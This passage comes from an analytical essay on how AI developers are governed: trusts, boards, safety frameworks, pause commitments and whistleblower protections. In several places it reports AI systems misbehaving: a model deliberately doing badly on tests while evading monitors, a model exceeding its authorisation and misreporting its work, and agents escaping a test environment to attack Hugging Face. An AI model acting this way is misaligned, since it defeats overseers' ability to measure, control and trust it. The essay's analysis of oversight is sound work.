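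OpenAI's staff could defeat the board only by threatening to leave, but Anthropic's staff could apparently do it by voting. A vote would damage the company less than mass resignations, and it might give the trustees time to present their evidence. But most of the voters would own stock whose price might fall sharply if Amodei left, and many would admire him. The trustees would have a good chance of winning only if they split the founders or persuaded the staff, which would require them to explain themselves far better than OpenAI's directors did.

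### What the trust has done so far

Almost all of the trust's publicly known actions are appointments. When Narasimhan joined the board in April 2026, directors appointed by the trust became a majority for the first time. The trust may have had the right to a majority long before then. One of the conditions in the earlier certificate was that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, and *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* cites a total of $13.7 billion raised by November 2024.

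The trust's appointees may not have held their majority for long. Jay Kreps, one of those appointees, left in May, and Business Standard reported in September that one of the seven seats was vacant. The trust's appointees probably held only half of the filled seats during those months. Finding a good director takes time, and nothing suggests that the vacancy changed any decision. Still, a guardian that expected a serious fight would probably have hurried to fill the seat and restore its majority.

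There is no public sign that the trustees have ever removed a director or opposed management. They may have objected in private to a launch, or to changes in Anthropic's scaling policy, but outsiders can't tell. The evidence about OpenAI is better because Kolter testified about delays that its safety committee requested. Anthropic could provide similar evidence by publishing, after some interval, what the trust asked for and what the company did.

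### The case that guardians do too little

Critics usually complain that guardians give in. Trustees with no stake in a company neither lose nor gain financially by restraining it, but they anger founders, investors and staff if they hold up a launch. If they let a risky launch go ahead, it will probably turn out fine, and nobody will blame them. They will also have learned most of what they know about the model from the people who want to launch it.

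Developers also need enormous amounts of money. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed about $900 billion to computing over the coming decades. A trustee can easily conclude that the mission requires revenue, and may be right, but could use the same reasoning to justify every launch. Employees and suppliers with shares, the superstakeholders discussed earlier, add to the commercial pressure.

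The override strengthens the complaint, as the critical post on the trust argues. Trustees who know that others can remove their powers may avoid any dispute serious enough to make others try. They could then lose most of their influence without anyone using the override.

### The case that they do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little but argue that they can also do too much. They call guardians "agents without principals" because guardians choose their own successors and answer to nobody. Because benefit to society, unlike profit, can't be measured, a company has no good way to reward guardians for pursuing their mission well. Guardians may therefore cause what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", harming investors while setting back the mission.

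Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker known for progressive politics. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed that independent directors would hold nine of the eleven board seats and choose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The independent directors looked after the "social mission" and the integrity of the brand, and could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably considered inconsistent with it.

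For two decades the directors and Unilever kept their disputes private. The directors say that in 2008 they persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont. In July 2021 they decided, over Unilever's objections, not to renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel. They opposed its sale in the occupied West Bank. According to Fried and Reiter, Zinger could not stop selling there, because Israeli law forbade him to discriminate between customers by location.

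Boycotts of Unilever followed. Fortune (2026) reports that seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company lost more in market value than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. In 2022 Unilever gave Zinger everything he needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, including in the territories, so the directors had helped to bring about the result they most wanted to prevent. Unilever moved its ice cream business into a separate company in 2025.

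Some of Unilever's losses had other causes, such as its failed attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, which also angered investors. But the directors still caused Unilever a great deal of trouble and did not get what they wanted. Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes that he and Reiter discuss, though they don't identify which.

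Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman. Investors nearly lost everything, and several of the researchers who seemed most concerned with safety, including Sutskever and Murati, later left to start competing companies. The board may have made OpenAI less safe. Fried and Reiter expect few companies to install guardians again without something like Anthropic's switch.

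### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

Charitable bodies have controlled large companies for decades without this kind of conflict. The Hershey Trust controls the Hershey chocolate company, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls a Danish drug company. Fried and Reiter attribute the difference to what the guardians want. The Hershey Trust supports a school for children from poor families, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for research and humanitarian work. Both get much of their money from the companies they control, so they benefit from profit just as other investors do. Other companies, such as Bosch and Patagonia, have owners with a mission but no outside investors who might oppose them.

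These guardians can still be forceful. In 2025 the chair of Novo Nordisk and six other directors stepped down after disagreeing with the foundation over how to recover from a slump in the company's American business. The company carried on, and its staff did not threaten to leave. But the foundation was demanding better commercial results, which is easier than demanding that a company give up profit for safety.

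By this reasoning, OpenAI is closer to Hershey than Fried and Reiter suggest. Its Foundation's purpose is much broader than running a school, but its giving also depends on the company's success. This dependence makes the Foundation less likely to do too much and more likely to do too little. Anthropic's trustees have no such income to protect, and the main restraint on them is the prospect of being overruled.

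### How strong is the argument?

Only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have a guardian that can override investors, as Fried and Reiter define it. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well elsewhere. This small sample is also skewed, because disastrous public fights make the news, while the public may never learn that a guardian privately got a factory kept open or a model delayed. The twenty years of private compromise at Ben & Jerry's should count as some evidence in favour of guardians.

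Everyone involved may also have agreed to accept harm to investors. Fried and Reiter concede this too, which is why their argument depends on guardians harming the mission as well. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning to Anthropic's investors in the filing about decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Despite this warning, buyers paid more than the company had first asked.

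The evidence that the guardians harmed their missions is weaker than it looks. Fried and Reiter themselves argue that the boycott lay outside Ben & Jerry's historical mission, which concerned issues like sustainable farming and was supposed to be nonpartisan. If so, the directors failed partly because they exceeded their purpose, and a clearer purpose might have helped as much as a switch. Nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have become if its board had never acted.

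Unilever reversed the most important decision of the Ben & Jerry's directors within a year because it controlled the operations, even though Fried told Fortune that the directors "could do whatever they wanted". OpenAI's board also lost, within days, although there was no switch to use against it. Investors and staff already had enough power to defeat these guardians in an open fight. A switch makes such a fight shorter and cheaper, which is good for investors, but it may also weaken the guardian in private negotiations, where guardians seem to be most useful.

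Both boards took a drastic step that depended on the cooperation of people they had not persuaded. A narrower power, like the one OpenAI's safety committee has over individual models, requires less cooperation and does less damage if the guardian is wrong.

### Developers without a guardian

Most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's competitors have no mission guardian. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, where founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google turned them down. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Elon Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX, and The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power in Musk.

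These founders can ignore investors who want faster profits, just as Anthropic's can, but nobody can overrule them if they want faster profits themselves. For years, Meta resisted activist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue.

Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do society much good, because competitors without guardians will rush to take any opportunity those companies give up. This is a good objection to a long unilateral pause. It is weaker when a guardian insists on better security or a few more weeks of testing, because the company's own model may then do less harm whatever its competitors release.

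## Rules and decision rights inside the company

Boards and trusts deal with only a few of the decisions that affect a model's safety. Executives and staff make the rest. For the most serious risks, they follow the company's safety framework, published rules that require safeguards or a halt when a model has dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December of that year, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

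### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the High threshold in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

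OpenAI staff test each model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. He also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without them. The board can reverse his decision, and since the 2025 restructuring the Foundation's safety committee has been able to halt a release.

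In August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might warrant a Critical rating for cyberattack capability. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). In later tests, Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so staff built another benchmark from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. While working on the new benchmark, Astra also discovered two flaws that nobody had known about. On 1 September, OpenAI rated the model Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and it released Astra two days later.

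The safeguards had improved. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that when the company instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. A model that did this unprompted could stay below a threshold it should have crossed, because the thresholds depend on tests.

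None of these three posts reports what the advisory group recommended or whether the safety committee reviewed the decision. Outsiders know what OpenAI decided and roughly why, but they can't tell whether anyone with the power to object did.

The other companies divide the work differently.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and write-up | Staff experts draft a risk report, and separate staff criticise it | Staff report on capabilities and safeguards | Staff test the model and argue that it is safe enough |
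| Recommendation | Internal reviewers give feedback | Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety councils |
| Decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or someone he designates | Internal governance bodies |
| Override | Board, whose majority the trust elects | Board, and the Foundation's safety committee | Google's executives and Alphabet's board |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying it out, but has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. The two share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after making it, unless the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from rivals' models. Then the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. In April 2026 the trust also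 gained the power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) change log.

Google DeepMind has published less about who decides. Its February 2025 framework named several internal councils, including one for AGI safety, that could approve the response to a dangerous capability. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced a third version of the framework, which covers more kinds of risk. Google has no mission guardian, so nobody outside the ordinary corporate hierarchy can overrule the councils.

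### Judging safety while keeping to a schedule

At all of these companies, the executives with the final say are also responsible for revenue and launch dates. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is the best-documented case of this arrangement going wrong.

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that NASA was under heavy pressure to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 2004. Managers had received a screensaver that counted down to the date. The chair of the team managing Columbia's flight was also due to help manage the next launch, which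 a serious foam problem would have delayed. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe.

Foam had come off on most earlier flights for which NASA had good pictures, although the shuttle's design requirements did not allow it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described the same pattern, which she called the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the 1986 shuttle loss. Engineers saw unexpected damage to the seals in Challenger's booster rockets, studied it, and judged it acceptable. Each safe return made the next, slightly worse case easier to accept. In Vaughan's account hardly anyone broke a rule, because people moved the limit a little at a time through the proper procedures.

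A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. If a flaw destroys one flight in 100, the chance of 50 safe flights in a row is still about 60%.

The Columbia board recommended an independent authority that would control technical requirements and all exceptions to them, and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, so that the shuttle programme could not cut its budget. This is one agency's experience, and the board judged the managers knowing that the shuttle had been lost. NASA also had other problems, such as a damage model that engineers had calibrated on much smaller debris. But NASA lost two shuttles in similar ways, 17 years apart and under different managers, so bad individual judgement is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

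Developers have also changed their own limits. In 2024 Anthropic finished a set of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard to leave out threats from sophisticated insiders, eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like".

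Anthropic disclosed all of this itself, and each step had a plausible reason. In the last case it also moved towards caution, by publishing a report on sabotage risk that its rules didn't yet require. But Vaughan's account would lead us to expect plausible reasons, so it is more informative to check whether a limit tends to move just before it would delay a launch. The May 2025 change looks bad by that standard.

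Developers sometimes keep to a limit even when it hurts them commercially. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, who said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. This is good evidence that safety staff at OpenAI can prevail over a launch date, but weaker evidence that they would prevail when customers wouldn't notice the danger, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit but argued that a private company should not be the one to make such decisions.

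### Separating builders from checkers

Several proposals would create, inside AI developers, something like the independent authority that the Columbia board wanted. Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) adapts a way of managing risk that is common in banking. The teams that build and sell models manage the risks of their own work. Specialists in risk, security and law advise and challenge them. Internal auditors, who do neither job and report to the company's board of directors, check whether the arrangement works. If a product team skipped a test and the risk specialists failed to notice, an auditor should find the gap and tell the directors without going through the chief executive.

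Banks widely used the three lines of defence model before the 2008 financial crisis, so having three lines does not guarantee effective risk management. Risk specialists often depend on the teams building the systems for information, and auditors can end up checking only that the paperwork exists. Schuett still recommends internal audit to frontier developers, partly because boards otherwise hear about risk mainly from the people they are supposed to supervise.

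No frontier developer has published a complete version of the model for AI risk. Anthropic comes fairly close, with separate reviewers for its risk reports, regular internal reviews and a roughly annual outside check. That outside check covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether it made good decisions. Alphabet and Meta have internal auditors, as large listed companies generally do, but their AI safety frameworks give the auditors no clear role. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal-compliance document, assigns oversight in Europe to the board of an Irish subsidiary and doesn't mention internal audit.

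OpenAI has also spread out its specialists. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July, weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denies disbanding it. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams handle biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI adds that they report to Jain. Specialists who work alongside developers learn about problems sooner, but they may find it harder to challenge close colleagues, and someone still has to consider all the risks together.

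A chief risk officer could do that. American rules require the largest banks to have one who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Reporting to the committee matters most when the chief executive is the problem. No frontier developer is known to have given an AI risk officer the same standing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has similar duties, but Jared Kaplan, who took the role in 2024, was also a founder and the chief science officer. His expertise made him hard to mislead, but he also had to judge the safety of research that he led, a combination of jobs that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned against.

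An ethics board would bring in outsiders. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) treats the choice between advisory and binding votes as one of the main design questions. The advisory board of Axon, which makes Tasers, voted in 2022 against a trial of Taser-armed drones. When the company announced plans for such drones anyway, nine members resigned, and Axon suspended the project. Resigning gave the members some influence, but they could use it only once. Google dissolved an outside AI council in 2019, little more than a week after announcing it, following protests over its membership.

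A company can give outsiders a binding vote. Meta's Oversight Board, whose costs are paid by a trust, can overrule the company on whether to remove a particular post, though it has no authority over AI models. The closest equivalent for model releases is the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, but its members are not outsiders in the same sense, because the Foundation's board and the company's board share many members. Posts are also easier to rule on than models, since outsiders can read the whole post.

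Any of these bodies needs resources that the people it checks can't take away. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on controlling superintelligent AI. The team lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, said when he left in May 2024 that it had struggled to get computing power. Under OpenAI's current framework, the chief executive still decides how much to spend on carrying out the framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is supposed to make sure that the company's scaling policy has enough resources, but the policy sets no minimum.

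### Promises to pause

All of these arrangements assume that the rules don't change while people are applying them. A safety framework is mostly a company's promise to itself, which it can rewrite. The promise to stop has changed most, because it could be the most expensive to keep.

Anthropic's original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic replaced this commitment in February 2026, in a rewrite of the policy that Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the most significant so far.

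Anthropic now promises to delay a "highly capable" model in only two situations. A model is highly capable if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
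| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good |
| A close race in which some rival is careless | No promise to delay |

The close race with a careless rival is the most dangerous of these situations and possibly the most likely. Anthropic can still pause in that case, as it said in an April update. But it could always pause, and the old policy was valuable because it required Anthropic to do so.

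OpenAI kept stronger wording. Its 2023 framework allowed further development only of models that rated High or below with safeguards in place. Under the 2025 version, staff must "halt further development" of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, eleven days after announcing that Astra might be Critical.

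OpenAI never announced a complete halt. It had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, but smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. It then published a post that both described the safeguards a Critical model needs and found that Astra had them. This may satisfy the wording of the rule, but it means that OpenAI set the standard and judged its own compliance at the same time. By November the company had released another Critical model, GPT-6.2. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its ratings.

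The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, publicly admit the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition is weak, because almost any safeguard would meet it if the rival had none.

Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, allowed for pausing development or deployment, or taking other precautions, if a model neared a dangerous level before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules. In its own framework that month, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk the company could not reduce. But a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a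 catastrophe, so it might not qualify if an equally dangerous model, such as a rival's, was already available.

### Was it ever a commitment?

Anthropic (2026) presented its rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its main reason for dropping the pause was that total risk depends on every developer. If careful developers stopped and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

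Critics answer that if a company drops a promise when it becomes hard to keep, it was never committed to it. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that Anthropic could have made its original promise conditional on other companies' behaviour, and called the switch "massive". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, but concludes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments".

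The critics seem right about the promise. Anthropic already had competitors when it wrote the first policy in 2023, so it could have made the argument about rivals then, and people had good reason to take the pause at face value. Anthropic may still be right that a long pause by one company would do little good. If it was never going to keep the old promise in a close race, it was better to say so in advance than to break the promise during the race.

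Whether stopping gives away the lead also depends on how long the stop lasts. In 2026 OpenAI paused training, delayed Astra by several weeks and cancelled GPT-6.1, yet it was still releasing some of the world's most capable models in November. A company near the front can apparently delay for weeks without falling behind, so Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise to make short pauses, even if a year's delay would lose the lead.

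Conditional promises can also leave every company waiting for the others, if each will restrain itself only once it has strong evidence that the others have. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

### Making the rules harder to change

At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides. The chief executive can therefore change rules that bind the chief executive, subject to the board. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is slightly stricter, because the Foundation's safety committee sees any material change and the company publishes its reasons within 30 days. At Anthropic, the board must approve changes to the company's policy after consulting the trust. The trust elects most of the directors, so its view should have some influence, but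 it cannot veto the policy.

Notice periods would make it harder to adjust a rule to suit a particular model. Anthropic publishes each change on or before the day it takes effect, which can mean no notice. OpenAI may publish a change to its governance framework up to 30 days after it takes effect. A company could promise 90 days' notice before loosening a rule while remaining free to tighten one immediately. Under that promise, Anthropic could not have narrowed its security standard eight days before a launch. The promise would need an exception for rules that turn out to be dangerous or impossible to follow, and the board or trust could control its use.

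Publishing every change takes little effort and does some good, though a company can decide to accept the embarrassment and make the change anyway. Anthropic has posted marked-up copies of its recent revisions that show what it altered. After the February rewrite, readers pointed out two unclear passages, one of them about what counted as doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic clarified both within six weeks, but readers could not get it to restore the pause.

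A contract with an outsider is stronger than a rule the company can rewrite alone. The Foundation's safety committee has such a contract with OpenAI because two attorneys general insisted on it. A developer could make similar promises to a lender, a cloud provider or a large customer and agree to pay if it broke them. In the earlier example of a company that gains 4 by launching too soon, a penalty of 5 would make waiting the better choice.

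The choice of outsider matters as much as the size of the penalty. A lender who would be owed 5 for a premature launch gets nothing if the company waits. The company could offer the lender 2 to waive the penalty, then launch and keep the other 2, leaving both better off than if the company had kept its promise. Someone who cares only about money will usually sell the right to object. The contract is more likely to hold if the other party shares the company's stated purpose, as the Foundation is supposed to, or if several parties with different interests must all agree to a waiver.

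## Employees as a check on their employer

If a developer breaks its own rules, its staff will usually know before anyone outside does. A regulator may read that a model passed its safety tests, but the engineer who ran them knows whether the team cut any of them short. Staff are also hard to replace, because few people can train a frontier model and rival companies are eager to hire them. Employees can check their employer by objecting inside the company, refusing to do the work, resigning, or telling outsiders.

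### What staff can achieve

Employees' refusals tend to work when many people join in and giving way costs the company little. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, which was worth little to it. It also published AI principles, including a promise on weapons that it later dropped.

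AI companies now find it harder to turn down military work. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety, still lists both companies among those that have dropped earlier bans and are seeking defence partnerships.

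A single resignation does a company much less harm, but it can attract attention. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026. PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he thought the companies were not developing AI responsibly. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, reports that alarm about AI grew after he resigned, while senators were negotiating a bill to make developers show that they take reasonable precautions.

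Resigning also has a drawback for safety, because the company loses someone who might have objected next time. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024.

Objecting inside the company keeps its secrets safe and lets the employee stay, but it works only if someone with power listens. When the law firm WilmerHale investigated Sam Altman's conduct after OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, employees had no confidential way to give it information, according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer. Anyone with damaging evidence about Altman had to give it under their own name while he was running the company again.

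Telling outsiders can bring in people with the power to force a change. It is also the riskiest choice for the employee.

### Contracts and shares

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity and released most former staff from the promise.

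In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help. Those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories came from legal conduct.

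OpenAI said in 2024 that it had removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Anthropic admitted that July that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. It repeated that promise for future agreements in its 2025 scaling policy. Meta, by contrast, won an emergency arbitration order in March 2025 that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting a critical memoir.

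Confidentiality agreements remain standard, and developers have good reasons for them, since a rival or a foreign government could use their research. But employees can find it hard to tell where their duty of confidentiality ends. American trade secrets law protects someone who confidentially gives a secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. That protection does not cover an engineer who reports a legal training run because they think it is reckless. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment before attacking Hugging Face. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen that the agents might break out and warned a government body.

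Unvested shares discourage employees from speaking out even when the law is clear. A researcher might have $8 million of shares due to vest over the next two years and think that a public warning carries an even chance of being dismissed and losing them. Speaking now would cost the researcher $4 million on average, and waiting until the shares vest would avoid that loss. Many people in that position would wait, and by the time they spoke, the model they were worried about would be long out of date.

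### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law specifically protecting whistleblowers at frontier AI developers. A federal bill would go further.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Pending in early November 2026 |
| Who is protected | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and contractors |
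| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public |
| Whom they can tell | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | People inside the company and the federal government |

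SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An employee who fears an incident that would kill ten people must therefore show that the company broke a law, and California's general whistleblower statute may then also help. The limit on which employees qualify is probably more serious. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who builds data pipelines and finds a hidden test result may have no protection under SB 53, although a safety researcher who found the same result would.

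The law is fairly strong for the employees it covers. An employee only has to show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, update each person who files one every month, and brief their officers and directors every quarter.

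Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. Its main advantage is that it would protect employees who report a danger even if the danger is neither illegal nor catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues note that the bill's "substantial and specific" standard has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration.

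In June 2026 two of the sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that in late September Grassley also tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. If neither version passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the protections in the next one.

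The bill offers no reward, whereas the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people whose tips lead to large penalties for securities fraud. A reward would help the researcher with $8 million at stake more than a right to sue would, but it might also encourage weak complaints.

New York's attorney general has opened a confidential portal where people can report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as an exception among states, most of which protect only reports of lawbreaking.

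### Companies' own policies

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over exit agreements. The policy forbids retaliation, says that staff may go to government agencies, and set up a hotline for anonymous reports. Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to a board member if the complaint was about that officer. This exception matters because the officer was also a founder.

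SB 53 now requires the largest developers to have an anonymous reporting channel, so having one no longer distinguishes a careful company. A more useful test is whether reports can reach someone the chief executive can't dismiss. At OpenAI that could be the Foundation's safety committee, and at Anthropic the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks for quality but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at some Chinese developers, including Z.ai and DeepSeek.

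### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

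*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the public list, shows 1,134 signatories by the end of that day, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did too. The article adds that the signatories disagreed with one another and that the text they signed did not call for a pause.

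The letter was hardly a check on employers, since its signatories asked them for nothing and OpenAI issued a statement supporting work on the same tools. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The letter's value was mostly political, because it made talk of a slowdown harder to dismiss as the view of people who didn't understand the technology. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Some may simply value their privacy, but that is a striking number for a request their own executives supported.

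### The October dismissals

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and investigated the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the company blamed how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

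Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

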